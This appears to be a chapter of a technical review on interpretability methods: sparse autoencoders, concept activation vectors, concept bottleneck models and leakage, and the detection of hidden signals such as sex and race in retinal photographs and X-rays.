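A sparse autoencoder can produce readable entries even from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each sampled entry and then use the description to predict where the entry would be active. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random models.

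In most of the random models, each token still has its own consistent pattern, and later layers preserve some of it. A dictionary can therefore contain an entry that responds to a single token, and a language model can easily describe that entry. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random pattern every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance.

The trained models differed from the random ones in a way that the scores did not capture. In later layers, the trained models' entries became active on a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while the random models' entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Tests that change an entry provide further evidence of learning. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet changed its answers coherently, which could not happen in a random network because its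 answers are already meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of which were common features.

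The bias towards common features matters for explanation because a rare feature can determine a particular decision. Templeton and colleagues had seen a related pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a less common concept needed a larger dictionary to get its own entry. Recovery also depends on the type of autoencoder. When all the artificial features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

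The same researchers then restricted what autoencoders could learn from Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed each entry's direction at a random value. In another, they fixed the pattern of activity that switched each entry on. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionaries |
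|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property of an answer | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similar scores show that these measures cannot confirm that a dictionary has found the network's own features. They don't show that random directions are just as good, because training still adjusted part of every autoencoder. The third restriction is also fairly loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting value, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in that layer.

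Korznikov and colleagues recommend routinely comparing new methods with their restricted autoencoders. Clearly beating these autoencoders would be better evidence that a method has learned features than a high score alone.

### Mixing in the busiest entries

Average scores can also hide problems in a few very active entries. Ronge and colleagues found a supposed climate-change entry that was active on more than 96% of tokens. It would count only once in an average over 32,000 entries, but it would appear in explanations of almost every answer.

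Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how much each entry contributed to the total activity on each input. They examined hundreds of dictionaries, each with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 entries. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active entries supplied 7.8% of the total. In some dictionaries, they supplied more than 30%.

The entries with the largest shares of activity tended to be less interpretable than others, and their directions were more likely to be near-duplicates. An explanation that lists only the most active entries would therefore tend to include some of the least interpretable ones. Requiring fewer active entries may make this worse. In GPT-2, sparser dictionaries concentrated more of their activity in a few entries in 17 of the 18 groups that Zhang and Wang compared.

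Ordinary tests can also miss mixed meanings in rare entries. Suppose an entry responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only one token in ten thousand. A random sample of test sentences will probably mention neither, so the incomplete description "Socrates" will seem correct. Zhang and Wang propose measures that give more weight to dominant entries and check whether a description distinguishes high from low activity.

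Their results show that the readability of a random sample of entries is a poor guide to the readability of an explanation, because the entries in an explanation are not chosen at random. They don't show that most of a dictionary is unreadable. In the median case, more than nine tenths of the activity came from outside the top ten entries.

### A few interactions among parts of the input

A compact description can use parts of the input instead of directions inside the network. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, tried to describe a network's output using combinations of these parts. One of their examples is the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word means that alone.

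The method hides some parts of an input and records how the network's score changes. Let v(T) be the score when only the parts in set T are visible. The interaction among the parts in a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every set T contained in S

Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two sets. For two words, the interaction is the score with both visible, minus the scores for each word alone, plus the score with neither. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for both words, 0.1 for "green", 0.2 for "hand" and 0 for neither. The interaction is then 1.7, the part of the score that depends on both words being visible together.

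Adding the interactions for all possible sets always gives the network's exact score. This is true of any function, so it is not evidence for or against a network using concepts. With n parts, there are 2ⁿ sets, or 1,024 for ten parts. The method gives a compact description only if most of the interactions are close to zero.

Li and Zhang studied small networks that classified handwritten digits, faces with glasses, three-dimensional objects, Wi-Fi signals and positions in noughts and crosses. Only about 20 to 80 interactions per input were more than a twentieth as strong as the strongest one. For objects such as motorbikes, they used 8 to 10 named parts, including the seat, the light and the front wheel. In one network, the combination of the light, front wheel and middle of the frame consistently counted as evidence for a motorbike.

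Many of the same interactions appeared on different inputs, and a list of 30 to 100 covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions within a category. Two networks trained on the same task shared 50% to 95% of their strong interactions, depending on how strong an interaction had to be to count, while randomly chosen sets shared less than 5%. Both results would be surprising if the interactions were just a by-product of the formula.

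The pattern weakened when Li and Zhang added incorrect labels or noise to the training data. They also trained networks on pictures in which colour alone gave the answer. These networks relied much less on combinations of parts, so the explanation could be simpler still. Li and Zhang cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that supports the general pattern, but say that a proof covering all such cases may not exist.

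The size of the description depends heavily on how researchers divide the input. If we applied the same threshold to a plain average of 900 independent weak cues, nearly 800 of them would count as strong on a typical input. Grouping the cues into ten parts first would leave at most ten strong interactions, although the classifier would be the same.

Named parts can also contain cues that people can't read. If a network recognises a wheel from a faint pattern in the wheel's pixels, hiding the wheel also removes the pattern. An explanation that names the wheel will then be right about where the evidence was but wrong about what the network detected. Sparse interactions therefore show that a decision can be described briefly in terms of chosen parts, but not that the features within those parts are readable.

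### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe. For example, weight-sparse training forces most of a network's weights to be zero, so each unit has only a few connections to follow. Barez and colleagues include it among the methods that build interpretability in from the start.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For each of several simple tasks, they removed everything the model did not need. The remaining units often corresponded to natural concepts, and only a few understandable connections joined them. This avoids some of the problems with dictionaries, because the units and connections are part of the model itself.

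Sparser weights made a model of a given size less capable. Larger models improved the balance between capability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. The experiment shows that a language model can perform some tasks through compact, readable circuits, but ordinary training may not produce them. The team also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

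### What would settle the question

To show that a network's decisions have a compact, readable description, researchers would need to choose a task and a maximum number of features, such as twenty. They would then describe each feature in words, without simply naming the answer. For new inputs, people who had seen only the descriptions would estimate how active each feature should be. The researchers would set the features to those estimates and replace everything else in the layer with its average value. If the network kept nearly all of its accuracy, the descriptions would contain almost all the information needed to make the decisions.

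This test is stricter than the usual test of a dictionary, which rebuilds the activations from the exact activity of the dictionary's entries. An entry can carry information that its description omits, and the usual test counts that information as if the description included it. The features should also reappear in independent training runs, and the same procedure should fail on a network with random weights.

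If twenty features preserved the accuracy when their exact values were used, but not when people estimated those values, the signal would be compact but the descriptions of the features would be inadequate. Better descriptions might fix this. If several groups of people repeatedly failed to predict the features' values, even after studying many examples and seeing the effects of changing the features, that would be good evidence that the features were unreadable.

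It is harder to show that no compact description exists, because an untried set of directions might always work better. The best evidence would come from running several search methods on both the network in question and test networks built to depend on twenty known features. Suppose every method recovered the known features in the test networks but needed hundreds of features to preserve accuracy in the network in question. It would then be unlikely that the methods had simply missed a compact description.

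## Whether a short list of concepts can explain a decision

With sparse autoencoders, people find features first and name them afterwards. In concept-based explanation, they usually start with a named property, such as stripes, and measure how much a network's decisions depend on it. The resulting explanation is short and readable, but it may cover only a small part of what produced the decision.

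### Testing a network for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method. To find out whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
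3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the zebra score rises or falls when the activations move a tiny step in that direction.

If h(a) is the zebra score for activations a, and v is the concept vector with length 1, the change per unit step is

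S = ∇h(a) · v

The concept's score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its average score differed reliably from 0.5. This test rejected dots as a concept for zebra photographs, despite their high score. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but also "female" for aprons.

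They also tested the method on networks for which they could check how much the picture mattered. They printed captions on photographs, such as the word "cab" under a cab, and made the captions more reliable for some networks than for others. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture, and the concept scores closely matched this measure. Heat maps of important pixels were much less helpful. Fifty people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right 52% of the time.

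A high score means that the output is sensitive to the concept, but it counts only the direction of the change, not its size. In the classifier that averages nine hundred weak cues, raising any cue raises the average on every input, so every cue gets a perfect score of 1, although each one alone is right only 54% of the time. An explanation that listed five of these cues, each with a perfect score, would look convincing, but the five together are right only 59% of the time.

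### What a concept vector stands for

The vector captures whatever separates the examples from the random pictures, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind. Freiesleben describes a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector for "basketball" could then stand for orange, and a network that recognises tangerines by their colour would seem to rely on basketballs. Adding pumpkins to the random pictures and blue basketballs to the examples would separate the two properties, but researchers can only remove the confusions they think of. Freiesleben adds that the method cannot test for features outside human concepts, because nobody could collect examples of them.

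Such mixtures also occur in practice. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes vectors that encode two concepts at once, such as striped and red, so researchers who test for one unknowingly test for the other too. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds that, for photographs of celebrities, the vectors for concepts such as beard, moustache and make-up overlap heavily. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

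Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, showed how far correlations can mislead such tests. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained an artificial mark imitating a microscope lens. They then tested it on images in which the mark often accompanied melanoma, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier cannot have learned to use the mark, yet a linear probe assigned the mark up to 12% of the total importance, and two versions of the concept-vector method also flagged it.

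Their own method analyzes all the listed concepts and the correct answer together, and assigns any overlap to whichever contributes most. It attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers.

### How much of the accuracy a list recovers

Several concepts can each pass a test of sensitivity while the main one is missing from the list. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a measure for the whole list. They calculate how strongly each part of an input matches each concept's direction, and set weak matches to zero. A small extra network learns to rebuild the layer's activations from these numbers alone. The rest of the original network then gives its answer from the rebuilt activations, and

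completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 86% of the time. Completeness is then (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.8, so the list recovers four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

Leaving out one concept can make the others useless for predicting a model's output. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs yes when an odd number of independent features are present, each with a probability of one half. Someone who knows all but one of the features can do no better than guess, so completeness is 0, and adding the last feature raises it to 1.

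On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that was 90% accurate at telling praise from criticism. A search procedure found the concepts, and Yeh and colleagues describe each by the most common words in the phrases closest to it. Two come close to restating the verdict, one with "worst", "awful" and "waste" and the other with "excellent", "perfectly" and "wonderful". The other two have words such as "not", "make" and "too", or "like", "see" and "character", and are hard to name, so the explanation is less satisfying than it first looks. Adding phrases from the four concepts to the end of reviews did change the classifier's average score, from 0.52 to between 0.10 and 0.68, while adding random sentences gave 0.50. For photographs of fifty kinds of animal, the list had 53 concepts.

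Even a completeness of 1 would not show that the model uses the concepts, because the extra network can exploit any correlation between the concepts and the answer. For example, a classifier might recognise buses from a faint pattern in the paint, although its activations also encode large wheels. If the two always occur together in the test images, the extra network can recover every answer from the wheel scores, even though hiding the wheels would not change the classifier's decisions.

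A set of meaningless directions can also be complete. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that scores along a random direction still carry information about the answer. If we take as many random directions as the layer has units and keep the weak matches, the scores will almost always determine the activations exactly. The formula also compares overall accuracies rather than individual answers, so a model and a list of concepts that are each right 95% of the time could disagree on up to a tenth of the inputs.

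### Letting the images supply the concepts

Researchers who choose concepts in advance will miss any they didn't think to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found candidate concepts automatically. They took 50 photographs of one category, cut each into pieces at three scales, and ran the pieces through an image classifier. They then grouped the pieces that produced similar activations and discarded the outliers. They treated each remaining group as a concept and scored its importance with a concept vector.

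The groups made sense to people, though they agreed less on what to call them. Participants found the odd one out among six pieces 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When participants were asked to describe a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

The network reached roughly 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the pieces that belonged to the five most important concepts. Removing those pieces made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted pieces from a category's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 categories, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, much as we would expect from the success of BagNets.

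The method also found that players' jerseys, which few people would have put on a list of concepts, mattered more for basketball than the ball did. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

However, naming a piece of the image may show only where the evidence was. If a network recognises a wheel from a faint pattern in its pixels, the name "wheel" does not describe that pattern. No single piece would contain a pattern spread thinly over the whole image.

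### Networks that must decide from named concepts

Engineers can build a network that has to use certain concepts, rather than search for concepts in a finished one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two stages. The first stage predicts a fixed set of named concepts from the image, and the second makes the decision from those predictions alone. Ilyas and colleagues thought models would have to be trained differently for explanations to be both readable and faithful, and this is one way to do it.

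One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained the stages in three ways. Independent training uses the true concept labels as inputs to the second stage. Sequential training instead uses the predictions of the first stage, which has already been trained. Joint training adjusts both stages at once, so the first stage's concept scores can change in whatever way improves the final answer.

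| Training | Birds misidentified | Typical error in arthritis grade (four levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.42 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.44 |

On the X-rays, using named concepts did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points. But named concepts let a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, the radiologist can change that one score, which updates the grade. In simulations, correcting some of the concepts raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary network.

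The bird models predicted the attributes with an error of only 3% to 4%, but this does not show that they used the right part of the bird. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network could therefore identify the species first and infer the wing colour from it, although it was meant to infer the species from the attributes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same two tasks. They mapped which pixels influenced each concept prediction and found that accurate predictions need not depend only on features of the concept.

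### Information hidden in the concept scores

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "black wings" has to be above 0.5 for any bird that has them. Training the model's two stages together could produce scores of 0.6 for crows, 0.75 for ravens and 0.9 for cormorants. All three scores would be correct about the wings, but the second stage could also use the exact number to identify the species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that decides whether a person is male and uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team.

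One way to detect leakage is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts' meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ran this test and a second one, which compares the model's accuracy when it uses its own concept scores with its accuracy when it uses the true ones. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, but the earlier label-free type leaked strongly.

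*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage, which is how much more a model's predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the concepts' true values do. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.05, while two designs that give each concept a richer representation scored 0.10 and 0.11. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not show that the concepts explain the model's decision.

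The simplest way to reduce leakage is independent training. The second stage is trained on yes-or-no labels, so it never learns to use small differences between scores. This may explain part of the four percentage points that independent training loses to joint training on the birds. Another option is to round every score to yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised limit on the information that gets through. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. This is possible because even 22 yes-or-no answers can form about four million patterns, and a model could mark a particular species by deliberately getting an unimportant concept wrong for it.

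Accuracy falls much more when the list leaves out important concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested bird models given only 22 concepts. An independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid with 500 additional unnamed activations was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts almost equally well. If chance is 0.5%, the first model's improvement over guessing is about 65% of the hybrid's, which gives a rough idea of how much the 22 concepts cover.

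Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is harmless, and often necessary, if the extra information sits apart from the named concepts, so that correcting a concept does not erase that information. To encourage this, the hybrid's training also penalised wrong answers when every named concept had its true value. Correcting the hybrid's concepts improved its answers only with this penalty. The concepts also kept their roles. For each species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights were the same as in the independent model, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that sparse autoencoders are similarly meant to confine a concept to a known place without removing everything else.

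The largest weights are a poor guide to what decides the answer, though, because five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones, as in the average of nine hundred cues. The hybrid's gain of 26 points also did not come from the meaning of the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a model without leakage explains no more and is far less accurate. The model without leakage does explain more, however, because its final step depends only on the 22 scores. The list therefore accounts for that step completely, even if the decision is worse. The better choice depends on whether the user most needs a right answer or a full account of how the model reached it.

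### Concepts written by language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models use concepts generated by a language model. These lists are easy to produce, but they are not short. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used 4,523 concepts from GPT-3 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an automatic procedure kept an average of 17 concepts for each of CIFAR-100's 100 categories after filtering.

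The lists are also somewhat arbitrary. When GPT-3 generated a new set of concepts for the label-free model, accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts behind individual decisions and their weights could be quite different. Two runs of a sparse autoencoder can likewise produce different dictionaries. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that a general list fixed in advance gave higher accuracy than concepts written by a language model for each category, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points in all four networks tested.

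*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) ran a stricter check on several bird models by replacing every concept name with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza". It shows examples in which an earlier model, VLG-CBM, still identified the bird from only one or two of these phrases. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the species for which a language model proposed it, so a "bird pizza" label reveals the species whatever the words mean. The examples do not show how often this happens, but they show that a model can give a correct answer with a two-concept explanation even when the meaning of those concepts contributes nothing to the answer.

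### The choice of examples and the limits of readers

Explanations also depend on the images that researchers use to define the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two standard collections of labelled images to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene. The concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, but were plaything and road with the other. The researchers labelled 123 units with both collections, and 60 of them got very different names, such as "pool table" and "horse" for the same unit.

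The concept vectors also changed with the image collection. For 32 concepts, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087), although each vector detected its concept well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend defining concepts with images similar to those used to train the network.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the categories they are supposed to explain. They scored how well a classifier could pick out each concept and category, adjusting for how common it was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network detects bathrooms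 more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't recognize a bathroom by first detecting a bathtub.

The comparison favours the categories because their scores came from networks trained to recognise them, while the concepts were scored with only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a scene-recognition network and found no significant difference, so this advantage is unlikely to account for the whole gap for scenes.

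Finally, they tested how many concepts people can use. They divided 125 people into groups that saw either 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each category and no concepts. The concept groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph. The last row of the table shows how often the explanation gave the network's actual answer when applied to the concepts people had marked. There were four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

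| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Network's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit for an explanation at 32 concepts, based mainly on what participants preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Most of the drop in participants' ability to recognize concepts had happened by 16 concepts, and nobody had to identify more than 32. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a radiologist with a list of familiar signs might manage more. Still, an explanation drawn from thousands of concepts will have to leave most of them out.

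### What an incomplete explanation is good for

A researcher needs only one correct concept to show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. The jerseys in the basketball photographs are a useful warning even if they account for only a small part of the network's accuracy. *FaCT* (2025) used concepts shared between categories to explain why a network confused basketball with volleyball. Balls, jerseys and limbs counted as evidence for both.

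A partial explanation can also help someone correct a model. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade of disease, the network gave weight to a sign that points to a higher grade, and often overrated mild cases. An eye doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to that sign.

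Rane and colleagues confirmed a suspected bias by retraining their network, which used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people. The original network was 60.0% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The analysis suggested that it was relying on sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the data. When they retrained the network on a subsample without that correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may have caused part of the drop, but most of what looked like a signal of drinking was probably a signal of sex.

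Showing that a model is unbiased is much harder, because the model could be relying on a concept missing from the list. Rane and colleagues also examined a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. None of 30 listed concepts, such as sex, income and scanner settings, accounted for more than 1% of the variation in its estimates. Real age accounted for about 77%, but this doesn't explain how the network recognises an older brain. Neither age nor the listed concepts linearly explained the remaining 22% or so. Researchers hope to use the difference between a person's estimated and real age as a sign of disease, but the concepts leave much of that difference unexplained.

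## Sex and race predicted from medical images

In several medical studies, a network predicted a patient trait that specialists did not know could be detected in the images. Researchers therefore had no list of concepts to test and had to search for a cue they could name.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. On two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients, the networks predicted sex with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5.

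In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of eye photographs, each pair with one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Another 31 people, who had never worked with such photographs, scored 52.0%. The network's comparable figure is about 97%, because its AUC measures the same kind of choice, between a random man and a random woman.

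Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with an AUC of 0.93. Their network still predicted sex on photographs from elsewhere, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024).

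Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions that influenced the predictions, using smaller and weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The evidence from Korot and colleagues' network instead pointed to the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. Delavari and colleagues describe a BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Most of its evidence for men came from the optic disc, and most of its evidence for women came from the area around the fovea. A heat map can show that the optic disc matters, but not which of its properties differs between men and women.

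### Turning the signal into stated properties

One way to look for what networks use to predict sex from retinal photographs is to test features doctors already know how to measure. Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements of the retina between men and women, and combining the ones that differed predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that testing 40 measurements on one set of photographs will produce some differences by chance. The measurements also came from clinical knowledge, so networks may use something else.

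Delavari and colleagues took their hypotheses from a network instead. They trained it to predict sex, studied its heat maps, and used a program to alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these impressions, the researchers hypothesized 14 measurable differences, such as a larger optic disc in men. Nine of the 14 passed a test on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine passed again on another 400. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

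| Property of men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 |
|---|---|---|
| More branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the larger sample, some to about a quarter of their original size. The larger optic disc, which had looked like one of the clearest differences, fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and failed the second test. The first test had made several weak or absent cues look strong.

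The researchers then spent about 15 minutes teaching the differences to the ophthalmologists and the untrained group, using descriptions, pictures and 50 practice pairs. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists chose correctly 65.9% of the time and the untrained group 66.2%.

Under the pooling formula, someone using five independent differences of the sizes in the last column would choose correctly in roughly 65% of pairs. Four of the five describe the same blood vessels, so they must overlap, and people may also have learned something else from the practice pairs. People's scores were not far below those of the network that had supplied the hypotheses. That network had learned from only 3,306 photographs, and its AUC was 0.73 on one test set and 0.66 on the other.

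Most of the signal that Poplin and colleagues found is therefore still unidentified. About 120 independent differences as strong as the average of these five would be enough to reach 0.97, but so would a single property that separated men and women by 2.7 standard deviations. Delavari and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and they mention a case in which experts had not realized how simple a cue was. People thought that telling male from female day-old chicks took years of practice, until researchers identified one distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, who then did as well as professionals.

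Sex differences in the retina may also vary with health. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained networks on retinal images from people with diabetic eye disease. These networks predicted sex at least as well as earlier ones trained on similarly small datasets, which may mean that the disease itself looks different in men and women. If so, a list of cues from healthy eyes would miss some of the cues these networks use.

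### Race in X-rays and scans

Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict race from several kinds of image. They used self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99, and it was 0.96 or above when they tested networks on X-rays from a different hospital system. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.90 on scans from elsewhere), about 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

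Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one at a time. For most, they measured how well a simple model could predict race from the suspected cue without using the image.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, in two collections | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |

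To test whether bone density explained the predictions, researchers removed the brightest parts of chest X-rays, which are mostly bone, and networks still reached 0.96 and 0.94. Some bone may have remained in the images. Disease is harder to rule out completely as an explanation. Networks reached 0.94 on X-rays with no sign of disease, but only 0.75 after training on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases. The drop may have occurred because balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

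Networks also did well on images filtered to keep only coarse shapes or only fine detail, some of which even radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when images were shrunk to 160 pixels across, and results from images of 4 by 4 pixels were still better than chance. Performance fell further with blurring, to an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72, and with added noise, to between 0.74 and 0.80.

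Gichoya and colleagues also divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. This result does not fit well with a large number of independent weak cues scattered evenly over the picture, because by the pooling formula, keeping only a ninth of such cues would lower an AUC of 0.97 to about 0.73. The squares must contain much of the same information. That could be one strong property of the whole picture, such as its contrast, or a set of weak properties that recur everywhere.

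A network with access to the full image might still ignore the cues that remain in a filtered or cropped one.

### How the image was made

Contrast and brightness depend partly on the patient's body and partly on the machine, its settings and the software that processes the picture. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) therefore reduced each X-ray to the number of pixels at each shade of grey. Most of the models trained on these counts reached an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70. The paper reports a best AUC of 0.77, but judging by the neighbouring figures, this may be the accuracy, with an AUC nearer 0.69. Gichoya and colleagues had got only 0.50 from average brightness. The full distribution of a property can thus be informative to a model even when a single number summarising it looks useless.

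Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single scanner model, with the voltage and exposure held nearly constant. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.99, so differences in those settings cannot be the only source of the signal.

Lotter reported in 2024 that the way an X-ray is taken influences how well networks recognise race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites that work as evidence that technical factors, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute substantially to this recognition. A hospital might X-ray some groups of patients in bed more often than others, and a network could pick up the difference. People have a name for such a cue, and it has nothing to do with anatomy, much like the lens flare in Buckner's account of artefacts.

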